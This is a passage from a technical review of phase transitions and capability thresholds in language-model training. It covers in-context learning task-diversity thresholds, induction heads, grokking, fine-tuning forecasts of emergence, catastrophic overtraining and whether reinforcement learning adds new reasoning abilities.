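The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions of w, from about 2¹⁴ tasks at 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ at 16 and 2¹⁶ at 32. A simplified attention model by Lu and colleagues predicts the same proportionality. Its transition comes when the number of tasks equals the number of dimensions, since fewer tasks can't cover every direction that w might take. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that this transition remains when the training tasks resemble one another, whatever tasks the model is tested on. Zhao describes how such a transition becomes sharp in the limit where the dimension, the prompt length and the number of tasks all grow in proportion. But the measured thresholds are about 2,000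 tasks per dimension, compared with one in the simplified model. The simplified model may leave out the real transformer's ability to store thousands of separate tasks.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows how training proceeds on either side of such a boundary. With 10 tasks in 10 dimensions, training error fell almost to zero while error on new tasks rose. With 100 tasks, error on new tasks fell throughout training.

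Other settings moved the threshold too. Raventós and colleagues lowered it by increasing weight decay, which also reduced accuracy somewhat. Adding layers or widening the embeddings raised the threshold in a small transformer, although widening a larger one had no effect. So, up to a point, a network with more capacity needs more varied data before it generalises.

### Competing algorithms in one network

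A network's success on new tasks doesn't fully identify the algorithm it uses. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) mapped four phases, each corresponding to a different algorithm. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, where the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the current symbol. Each chain has 10 symbols and its own table of probabilities. The diagram's axes are the number of chains in the training data, from 4 to 2,048, and the number of training steps.

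A network can use either how often each symbol occurs or how often each symbol follows another. It can then use these counts to find the most similar training chains (retrieval) or to predict the next symbol directly (inference), which gives four algorithms. Only inference from the order of symbols works well on new chains.

Park and colleagues used two order parameters to tell the algorithms apart. They shuffled the symbols in the prompt and measured how much the predictions changed, since a network that only counts symbols should hardly be affected. They also gave the network a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains, as they will be if the network relies on retrieval.

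The networks relied on retrieval with few chains and on inference with many. In between, a network could start with retrieval, switch to inference and then slowly return to retrieval. Its ability to handle new chains therefore appeared and later disappeared, while its loss on familiar chains kept changing smoothly.

The team then modelled each network's predictions as a weighted average of the four algorithms, and the fit was almost perfect. They calculated the weights using only familiar chains, but the weights also predicted how performance rose and fell on new ones. This suggests that the algorithms coexist near a boundary and that one gradually replaces another, although a good fit to the outputs does not prove that the network runs four separate computations.

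Quadrupling the embedding width raised the number of chains needed for order-based inference 16-fold, to 1,024. Cutting the number of symbols from 10 to two made the chains so easy to store that this phase almost disappeared.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict such maps from a trade-off between fit and complexity. They used three kinds of task: estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn, linear regression and classification. In each, a memorising predictor M knows the training tasks and a generalising predictor G knows the wider distribution they came from. The order parameter is

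½ · (1 + (d_G − d_M)/d_GM),

where d_G and d_M are the network's distances from the two predictors and d_GM is the distance between them. It is 0 when the network matches G and 1 when it matches M.

Their theory treats training as gathering evidence for one predictor or the other. After t steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and taking the smallest file size. Early in training, the second term is larger and favours G, which does not need a list of tasks. Later the first term grows and can favour M instead. The boundary is where the two terms are equal.

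More training tasks make the list longer and usually reduce the benefit of memorising it, so the boundary moves to later steps. If α is 0.5, doubling the complexity term quadruples the number of steps before the switch to memorising, and halving ΔL quadruples it again.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, using checkpoints from 11 training runs for each map. Across 72 maps with different widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions, the predictions had an average R² of 0.97 for regression, an average agreement of 0.92 for classification and an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The predicted weight on memorising correlated at 0.98 or higher with the measured order parameter in all three settings. The theory is the closest thing to an equation for a whole phase diagram, but these figures cover only sequences from the training tasks, and the theory assumes that only two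 strategies matter.

This theory gives a rapid but smooth crossover. It also implies that a network trained on very many tasks should still drift slowly towards memorising, and Wurgaft and colleagues saw such a drift. Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, had found that networks above their threshold only moved closer to the general solution. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports a real threshold. It proposes a critical number of tasks above which a network never returns to memorising, and its estimates of the time needed to memorise appear to diverge to infinity at that number. The disagreement is hard to settle by experiment because a network that will never return to memorising looks the same as one that would do so only after the training run ends.

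### Percolation in an artificial language

A network can also generalise by linking facts that appear separately in its training data. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) studied this with an artificial language that has a grammar and rules about which words go together, so that, for example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into 10 classes. The network trains on new sentences at every step, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data.

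Training went through three stages. The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy at choosing verbs that fit their subjects and objects rose from almost zero to almost perfect, and it soon improved at putting scrambled sentences in order. After roughly 10,000 steps, it began to learn which descriptions fit which entities, and its accuracy at this reached 30% to 35%. Memorising the pairs it had seen would have given at most 20%, so it must have inferred some of the others.

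Lubana and colleagues explain the last stage by percolation, which describes how separate links join into a network. Imagine each entity and each property as a dot, with a line between any two that have appeared together. At first the lines form many small clusters. Past a critical number, one large cluster connects a sizeable share of the dots. A model could then infer that two members of the cluster belong together even if it has never seen them in the same sentence. For E entities and K properties, the critical number of random links is about

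√(E · K).

The size of the largest cluster grows continuously from zero past this point, as in a second-order transition.

The formula predicts that quadrupling the number of properties, K, doubles the steps before the last stage begins. When the researchers varied K, the curves for matching descriptions to entities lined up after they divided the steps by √K. The shift also appeared in the probability the network gave to valid words, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. The earlier stages did not shift, as expected, because the added properties did not affect them.

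Percolation explains how the threshold moves better than it explains where the threshold lies. The formula gives only about 4,000 links for this language, and the training batches would probably contain that many well before step 10,000. The network may need several examples of each pair before it can use the link. The formula also fails for the task of unscrambling sentences that contain descriptions, where the threshold rose in proportion to K^1.5, so four times as many properties delayed it eightfold. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this yet.

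### Starting weights that favour composing or memorising

The scale of the starting weights can determine whether a network combines simple operations or memorises their results. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a task in which these strategies give different answers. The network receives a number followed by two instructions, each of which is to add 5, add 1, subtract 2 or subtract 8. Of the 16 ordered pairs of instructions, 14 have correct answers in the training data. For "subtract 2, subtract 8", the training data give a total of −6 instead of the correct −10. The reverse order, "subtract 8, subtract 2", never appears in training.

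A network that has learned the separate operations will subtract 10 for the missing pair. One that treats the two orders as the same will copy the exception and subtract 6. The order parameter is how often the network gives each answer, and the axes are the number of layers and the initialisation rate γ. The starting weights of a layer with d inputs have a standard deviation of

d^(−γ),

so a larger γ means smaller weights. With 256 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.7 shrinks the typical weight from 0.06 to 0.02.

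Networks with small starting weights learned to compose the operations, while those with larger starting weights copied the exception. With very large starting weights, deep networks also failed on new examples of the pairs they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with small weights has to build up its capacity gradually, so it first finds the solution that needs the least capacity. Composing requires four operations, while treating the two orders as equal requires ten combinations.

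The map averages three seeds. For each seed, the researchers tried nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each answer separately. The map therefore shows which solutions are reachable at each point, and some points near the boundary might lead to either solution, depending on the learning rate.

The team found a similar trend in GPT-2, over a narrower range of γ. On two tests of recombining familiar phrases and commands, small starting weights with strong weight decay beat large starting weights with weak decay. Because both settings changed at once, these results don't show how much the starting weights contributed. On a logical reasoning task, networks with large starting weights memorised small datasets but generalised better once there was too much data to memorise. The boundary therefore also depends on the amount of data.

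### Which boundaries carry over to language models

Grokking maps depend heavily on using small datasets that the network sees many times. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* includes maps for computing x^y modulo m, with m from 97 to 1,997, so the full table grows from about 9,000 entries to about 4 million. As the table grew, the memorisation phase shrank and disappeared, while comprehension became more common. Grokking occurred mainly at intermediate sizes.

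Most of pretraining resembles the large end of this range, since a model sees much of its text only once or a few times. In the 2024 version of their paper, Lubana and colleagues argue that explanations of grokking that rely on complete memorisation are unlikely to apply when every example is new. Grokking did appear when modular addition was part of OLMo's pretraining, but those models saw the same 5,000 pairs repeatedly. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that grokking could become more relevant as developers run short of new text and train for longer on what they have. Developers can't work out from the phase diagrams of small tasks how many passes over the text that would take.

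Thresholds in data variety are more likely to carry over, because they appear even when the network never sees the same sequence twice. But variety is hard to measure at scale, since, as Raventós and colleagues note, nobody knows how to divide a large text corpus into tasks and count them. There is some evidence that strategies also replace one another at scale. OLMo-2 models judging which country is larger went through the same sequence of strategies as small models trained on controlled data.

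In the pretraining experiments, larger models learned facts and rules from a smaller share of the data, but in the in-context learning maps, larger models often needed more varied data before they stopped memorising. These results are compatible because extra capacity makes it possible to learn a rare task but also makes it easier to store the examples instead of the rule. A phase diagram should therefore have separate axes for how often a task occurs and how varied its examples are. For a common task with few variants, a larger model might be more likely to memorise.

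Boundaries in learning rate, weight decay and starting weights are the least likely to stay in the same place in language models, because a small network's settings affect only one task, while a language model uses the same settings for everything it learns. The pattern varies even among artificial tasks. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) found that weight decay determines whether a model reasons or memorises only during a short window of training on a composition task, and found no such window for modular arithmetic.

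The general direction of the effect may still hold. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that small starting weights and stronger weight decay also improved generalisation on natural-language tests and image generation. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) applies the same approach to language model pretraining. But a better average score does not reveal a phase boundary. Finding one would require varying the starting weights at several model sizes and using a test like Zhang's, in which composing and memorising give different answers.

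## Transitions measured in outputs and inside the network

A test that separates composing from memorising works only if researchers can describe both strategies beforehand. Nobody can do this for most of what a language model learns, and the marking rule of a benchmark also distorts its scores. Several groups therefore look for transitions in quantities they can measure without a right answer, such as the distribution of texts a model writes or the geometry of its internal activity. It is then hard to show that a sudden change in one of these quantities is related to an ability.

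### Comparing outputs on either side of a setting

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method that physicists use when they don't know a system's order parameter. It looks for settings at which the model's outputs change unusually fast:

1. Choose a control parameter and a row of evenly spaced values for it.
2. Sample many short texts from the model at each value.
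3. At each midpoint between neighbouring values, pool the L settings on its left and the L settings on its right. This gives two averaged distributions, P_left and P_right.
4. Calculate how much the two differ, and look for midpoints where the difference peaks.

The measure of difference that the team mostly used works out as

D = ½ Σ (P_left(x) − P_right(x))² / (P_left(x) + P_right(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. D is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no text in common. Nobody can add up all possible texts, but a language model gives the exact probability of any text it writes, so a large sample is enough for an estimate.

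If a model answers "True" 10% of the time on the left and 90% on the right, D is 0.64. A shift from 45% to 55% gives only 0.01. Because D scales with the square of the difference, halving the spacing between settings reduces a smooth crossover's peak to about a quarter of its height but leaves a true jump's peak unchanged. Repeating a scan on a finer grid can therefore help distinguish a jump from a crossover.

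### Peaks for a number, a temperature and a training step

In their simplest test, Arnold and colleagues varied a whole number T in the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" A Mistral model trained to follow instructions produced a curve with a clear peak at 42 that was almost flat elsewhere. A chat version of Llama 3 also had a peak there, but models with only pretraining did not. The peak shows that a model answers differently for numbers above and below 42, but not that its answers are right, because swapping "True" and "False" in every answer would leave the curve unchanged.

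When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. Their tokeniser stores numbers just below 2021 as one token and splits those from 2021 upwards into two, which probably explains the peak. A sharp, real change in the outputs may therefore have nothing to do with ability.

The second control parameter was the sampling temperature. The software divides each token's raw score by the temperature before choosing a token, so a low temperature nearly always gives the most likely token and a high one makes all tokens almost equally likely. For one prompt, a Pythia model with 70 million parameters had peaks near temperatures of 0.02 and 0.5, which separate repetitive, sensible and random text. Arnold and colleagues think the upper peak may be only a crossover. They saw a similar peak in a simple model that picks words by their overall frequency, regardless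 of context.

They also compared Pythia checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart. With very short prompts, such as "I" or "?", neighbouring checkpoints differed most near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. A single outlier checkpoint caused each of these peaks, and the outputs then returned almost to their earlier state, so the peaks did not mark new phases. Pooling six checkpoints on each side of the comparison averaged out the outliers and left one peak at the start of training and another around step 80,000, where the weights of one layer were also changing quickly.

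The method could in principle use model size as the control parameter, or several parameters at once. Using size would require many closely spaced model sizes and a baseline from repeated runs, because two models of the same size trained with different seeds give different answers to many questions.

### Word statistics in a small transformer

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for a transition in the words a model writes. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter network to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. Around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the data), several statistics shifted together while the loss stayed smooth. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed.

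Hong and Hong's main order parameter is the index of dispersion. They cut the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. Rare events that occur independently give an index of 1. The index for correct words started near 1 and fell, while the index for incorrect words started low and rose towards 1. They interpret this reversal as a sign of new order in the text.

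The same reversal follows from simple arithmetic. If each word is correct independently with probability p, the index is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 10% to 90%, the first falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9, without any new structure. The statistic may therefore show little more than the share of correct words. That share is subject to two hard cut-offs, because one wrong character makes a whole word incorrect and the model always wrote its most probable next character. A smooth improvement in predicting characters could produce much of this transition.

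### A map of internal geometry

Song and colleagues measured representations instead of outputs. At each layer, a network represents every token as a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The tokens of one document form a cloud of points. Let δ be the distance from the centre of this cloud to the average position of tokens from other documents, and let C be the covariance matrix, which records how far the cloud spreads in each direction. The two axes of the map are

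u = δ² / √(tr C²) and d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first measures how distinguishable the document is from others. The second is the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the rest, d_C is k. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

The researchers ran 96 long books, papers and government reports through each network and tracked u and d_C from layer to layer. They compared eight trained models, with about 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to 156 untrained runs, which used the same designs with random weights inside the transformer layers. All eight trained models settled in a small region around u = 1.08 and d_C = 117. Of the untrained runs, 58 mostly drifted towards a region where the tokens of a document nearly coincide, and 90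 towards one where documents are hard to tell apart. Smaller random weights generally led to the first outcome and larger ones to the second. The remaining eight untrained runs mostly ended in the same region as the trained models.

Song and colleagues' map shows internal geometry, not capabilities. They drew its boundary by labelling points from the deeper layers as trained or untrained. A position on the map belongs to the "working phase" if trained models contribute more than half the weight of the 2,000 nearest points. The calculation doesn't use performance on any task, and a different set of untrained networks could move the boundary.

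Song and colleagues then placed 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B on the map. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of its deep-layer points inside the working phase rose from almost zero to the great majority. Pythia's developers saved no checkpoint in between, so the change could have been gradual over about half a billion tokens. Position alone also misclassifies the untrained network at step 0, when 89% of its points already lie inside the working phase. To exclude this network, Song and colleagues used the motion between layers. At step 0, each layer keeps moving the points in the same direction as the layer before, whereas in trained models the direction of one move hardly affects the next.

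More than 99% of Pythia-1.4B's training came after this jump. But even the largest Pythia model still scores at chance on MMLU and GSM8K at the end of training, so being in the working phase is not enough for the abilities these benchmarks test.

### Induction heads and learning from context

The best-known internal transition involves a pair of attention heads that copy repeated text. If a passage contains the tokens A B and later another A, one head records which token preceded each position, and a second, called an induction head, uses this record to find B and predict it again. Olsson and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form within a short stretch of training, at the same time as a jump in how much a model benefits from earlier text.

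*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises experiments on 34 models that measured how much earlier context helps prediction, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this benefit rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while overall training loss showed only a small bump.

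Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. They considered their evidence strong for small attention-only networks but mainly correlational for large models. They also changed the architecture to build information about the preceding token into the attention calculation, which let the copying mechanism form within a single layer. With this change, one-layer models gained a form of in-context learning that they otherwise never acquire, and deeper models made the jump earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, describes this experiment.

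A later experiment showed that the jump measures a narrower ability than it seemed to. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model with HAPAX, a method that excludes from the loss any token the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier repeated pair. This removes 31.7% of tokens from the loss. They then tested the model on copying and on tasks, such as naming a country's capital, where it has to infer the rule from five examples.

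| Measure | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever put over 80% of their attention on the token to copy | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Final accuracy on 34 rule tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the correct answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Removing the same number of tokens at random hardly affected copying, so the effect depended on which tokens were removed. Under HAPAX, induction heads no longer formed suddenly, but the ability to infer rules appeared at about the same time as in ordinary training. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the benefit of context using only tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump.

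Induction heads are therefore good evidence of a threshold in copying, but poor evidence of a threshold in learning tasks from examples. Some weak copying heads survived in the HAPAX model and may still contribute a little to this learning. The main comparison used one seed per method, but two more seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter run gave similar results.

### A boundary for one internal mechanism

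Because induction heads are easy to measure, they can serve as the order parameter of a real two-dimensional map. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 two-layer models on text generated from the word-pair statistics of real web pages. One axis was frequency, the share of positions holding a token that had already appeared in the passage. The other was reliability, the chance that the same token follows it again. Their fitted boundary is

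reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

For induction heads to form, the pattern has to repeat about 37% of the time when 10% of positions hold a returning token, and about 89% of the time when 1% do. The boundary is fairly broad, since at a fixed frequency of returning tokens, the fitted strength of the best head rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the pattern's reliability increases by a factor of 2.3.

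In separate experiments on natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of training steps before the heads appear is about

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of passages in a batch and C is their length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. For models with at least two layers, the boundary on a plot of parameters against tokens would therefore be almost a horizontal line.

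Pythia's batches contain 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. That step falls between the two checkpoints where Song and colleagues saw their jump. The two changes could be connected, or they could both happen in a period when many things change at once.

The attention pattern and the behaviour it supports can also have different boundaries. Model size did matter for the copying test in the fifty Pythia runs, perhaps because ranking the right token first is harder than having a head attend to the right place. Aoyama and colleagues likewise found that accuracy at repeating random sequences rose slightly later than the attention score.

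### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss

Researchers can find induction heads because they know what to look for. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to search for sudden learning without naming the skill first. It splits the loss in two ways. It follows each example separately, and it divides every change in an example's loss among different directions in which the weights moved. If g is the gradient of the example's loss and Δ is the movement of the weights between two checkpoints, the part due to direction b is approximately

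(g · b) × (Δ · b),

plus a correction for curvature. The directions are those in which the loss surface curves most sharply at successive points in training. The method adds up these parts over time and groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a one. In the best of these groups, 51% of examples involved a carry, compared with about half of random additions at a given position. In the best POLCA group, 97% did. After the ordinary loss had levelled off, 35.5% of the POLCA groups still had a breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

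The researchers also trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, and the groups often matched grammatical patterns, such as noun phrases that rename the noun before them. The curves for single directions again changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same examples stayed smooth.

These results support the idea that many small transitions can add up to a smooth average, but they are weaker evidence of thresholds in ability. A sudden gain along one direction can be offset by losses along others, so the model's predictions may not suddenly improve. The method also discards examples whose loss rises along the direction being studied, which removed nearly half the tokens in the addition experiment. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that the method is hard to apply to large models because it needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation.

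### When an internal change is evidence of a threshold

An internal change and a new ability that appear together may share a cause or coincide by chance. This is especially likely early in training, because several kinds of attention head specialise in the same period. Disabling a mechanism in a finished model is more informative than timing, since it shows whether the model relies on that mechanism. But Barez and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the mechanism's formation caused the ability to develop. To test that, researchers have to change how the mechanism forms and see whether the ability's development changes too.

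The clearest example comes from a very small model. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces training to 19 quantities, three of which make up an induction head. When the researchers let only these three change, the head still formed, slightly faster than before, and the loss fell in much the same way. In larger models, copying later attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint can make an ability appear earlier. Barez and colleagues also describe work in which suppressing an attention pattern that follows grammatical structure delayed the ability that normally appears after that pattern.

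Researchers have also tested these transitions by changing the training data. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), giving extra weight to repeated text at some stages of training made induction heads form sooner, but doing so too early delayed or prevented them. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples that contributed most to the heads were spread evenly over training, although the heads appeared suddenly. When researchers inserted helpful examples during the transition, they helped the heads form regardless of which stage they came from. A sudden internal change therefore doesn't require a sudden change in the data.

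A model's behaviour can change sharply without a sharp change in any one component. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually learned to copy and together produced an abrupt transition. Similarly, in networks that grok modular addition, the mechanism that generalises grows steadily while test accuracy is still flat. Finding only gradual changes inside a model therefore doesn't show that an ability has no threshold.

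This gradual growth could in principle give warning of an ability before any test detects it. So far, nearly all the evidence is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, decide what to measure, and go back through the saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues conclude that no one should rely on such signals until they have predicted transitions in advance.

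## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as further axes

Most of the thresholds so far come from testing pretrained models without further training, often with a few solved examples in the prompt. A model that fails such a test may lack the ability, or it may have most of what it needs but be unable to show it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the two cases can look identical until someone fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on examples of the task. Bringing out a latent ability may take very little data and compute, so even people with few resources could do it. A phase diagram of pretrained models can therefore show a model failing at a task that it could do after a short fine-tuning run.

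### How fine-tuning moves a threshold

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured this effect on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from throughout pretraining and four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). They described accuracy on each task as

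accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, B the score below the threshold, E the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and A the slope after that. This is the same kinked curve that Du and colleagues found. Fine-tuning raised E, so weaker models with higher loss now scored above chance. More fine-tuning data raised it further. At any given loss, the shift was about the same for all three model sizes.

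The shift is regular enough to use for forecasting. With D fine-tuning examples, the threshold is roughly

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of the threshold for prompting alone. Suppose that k is 0.1, α is 1, C is 1.7 and the logarithm is natural. The threshold is then a loss of 2.55 with 5,000 examples, 2.32 with 500, and 1.86 with the five in a prompt. A researcher whose best model has a loss of 2.0 can observe the first two thresholds and estimate the third.

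Snell and colleagues fitted the law using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which scored at or near chance when prompted, and checked the forecasts against the larger models. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table compares the compute of the first model past the threshold with that of the most heavily trained model the forecast needed.

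| Task | How far ahead the forecast held, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 in the predicted loss can mean a large error in model size. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solves only 0.16%. The researchers estimated that the threshold was about 0.15 below that model's loss, which they converted to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against. They also chose the form of the law while working with the four benchmarks in the table, so a new task would test the law harder.

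A second OpenLLaMA series, which differs from the first only in its training data, reached its MMLU threshold at a higher loss on the same test text. The method correctly predicted from the 3-billion-parameter models which series would have the higher threshold loss.

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It could speed up the formation of a new mechanism or bring out one that already exists.

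### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Forecasts of this kind assume that a model with lower pretraining loss will also be better after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of replies to instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Overall, it did no better than the checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

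Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, a strong name for a loss of 2% or 3%. They explain it by two opposing trends. Longer pretraining improves the model but also makes it more sensitive to changes in its weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes the damage as a product, which gives

loss after fine-tuning ≈ L(D) + s(D) · d².

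Here D is the number of pretraining tokens, L(D) the loss before fine-tuning, d the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, and s(D) the sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises in the direction of fine-tuning. As D grows, L falls and s rises. Extra tokens start to raise the loss after fine-tuning when the second term grows faster than the first shrinks, and this happens sooner if fine-tuning moves the weights further.

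The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as token count. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more harm the longer a model had trained. With a high enough fine-tuning learning rate, the final loss first fell and then rose as pretraining grew longer.

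The learning rate schedule still seems to matter. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that, in five released models, sharpness increased as the learning rate decayed during pretraining. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a higher peak learning rate reduced sharpness, as did an optimiser designed to find flatter regions of the loss. There is therefore no single token count beyond which more pretraining becomes harmful.

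Springer and colleagues saw no decline in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model may not have reached the point where decline begins.

The assumption that more data never hurts thus held for the pretrained OLMo models but not for all the fine-tuned ones. On a map of fine-tuned models, a boundary could bend back along the token axis, so that a model just above a threshold at 2.3 trillion tokens falls below it at 3 trillion. The result also limits how well pretraining loss can predict performance after fine-tuning, since a small model trained for very long and a large one trained briefly may have the same loss but respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

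### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. To tell these apart, they use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem with probability p = 1% per attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Raising p to 50% multiplies pass@1 by 50 but raises pass@128 only from 72% to nearly 100%. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@k with a large k comes closer to showing which problems the model can solve at all. A phase diagram can have quite different boundaries depending on which of the two is the order parameter.

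Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. The researchers read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses don't explain its advantage. They conclude that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

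*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training corrected its answers to 29 GSM8K problems, and the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

These experiments used problems much like those in pretraining data. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead had a model write programs in an invented language for a robot-sorting puzzle, a task it could not have seen before. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. These 12,800 failures make an average success rate above about 0.02% unlikely. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because it learns from differences in reward between attempts, and every attempt earned a reward of zero.

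The researchers then trained the model with partial credit for each test case a program passed, before switching to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed. The success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%. All-or-nothing scoring probably made the rise steeper, but it can't explain the whole change, since the trained model solved every test problem and the original model had solved none.

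Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two results. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty.

| Operations in the test problem | Pretrained model in 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
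|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solves nearly all | Raises pass@1 but not pass@128 |
| 11–14 | Solves some | Raises pass@128 if training uses problems of this length |
| 15–20 | Solves almost none | Raises pass@128 if training uses problems with 11–14 operations |

Reinforcement learning therefore extended the model's range only when the practice problems were slightly too hard for it. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems like those in the first row. Sun and colleagues' partial credit may have worked by giving the model something within reach to practise.

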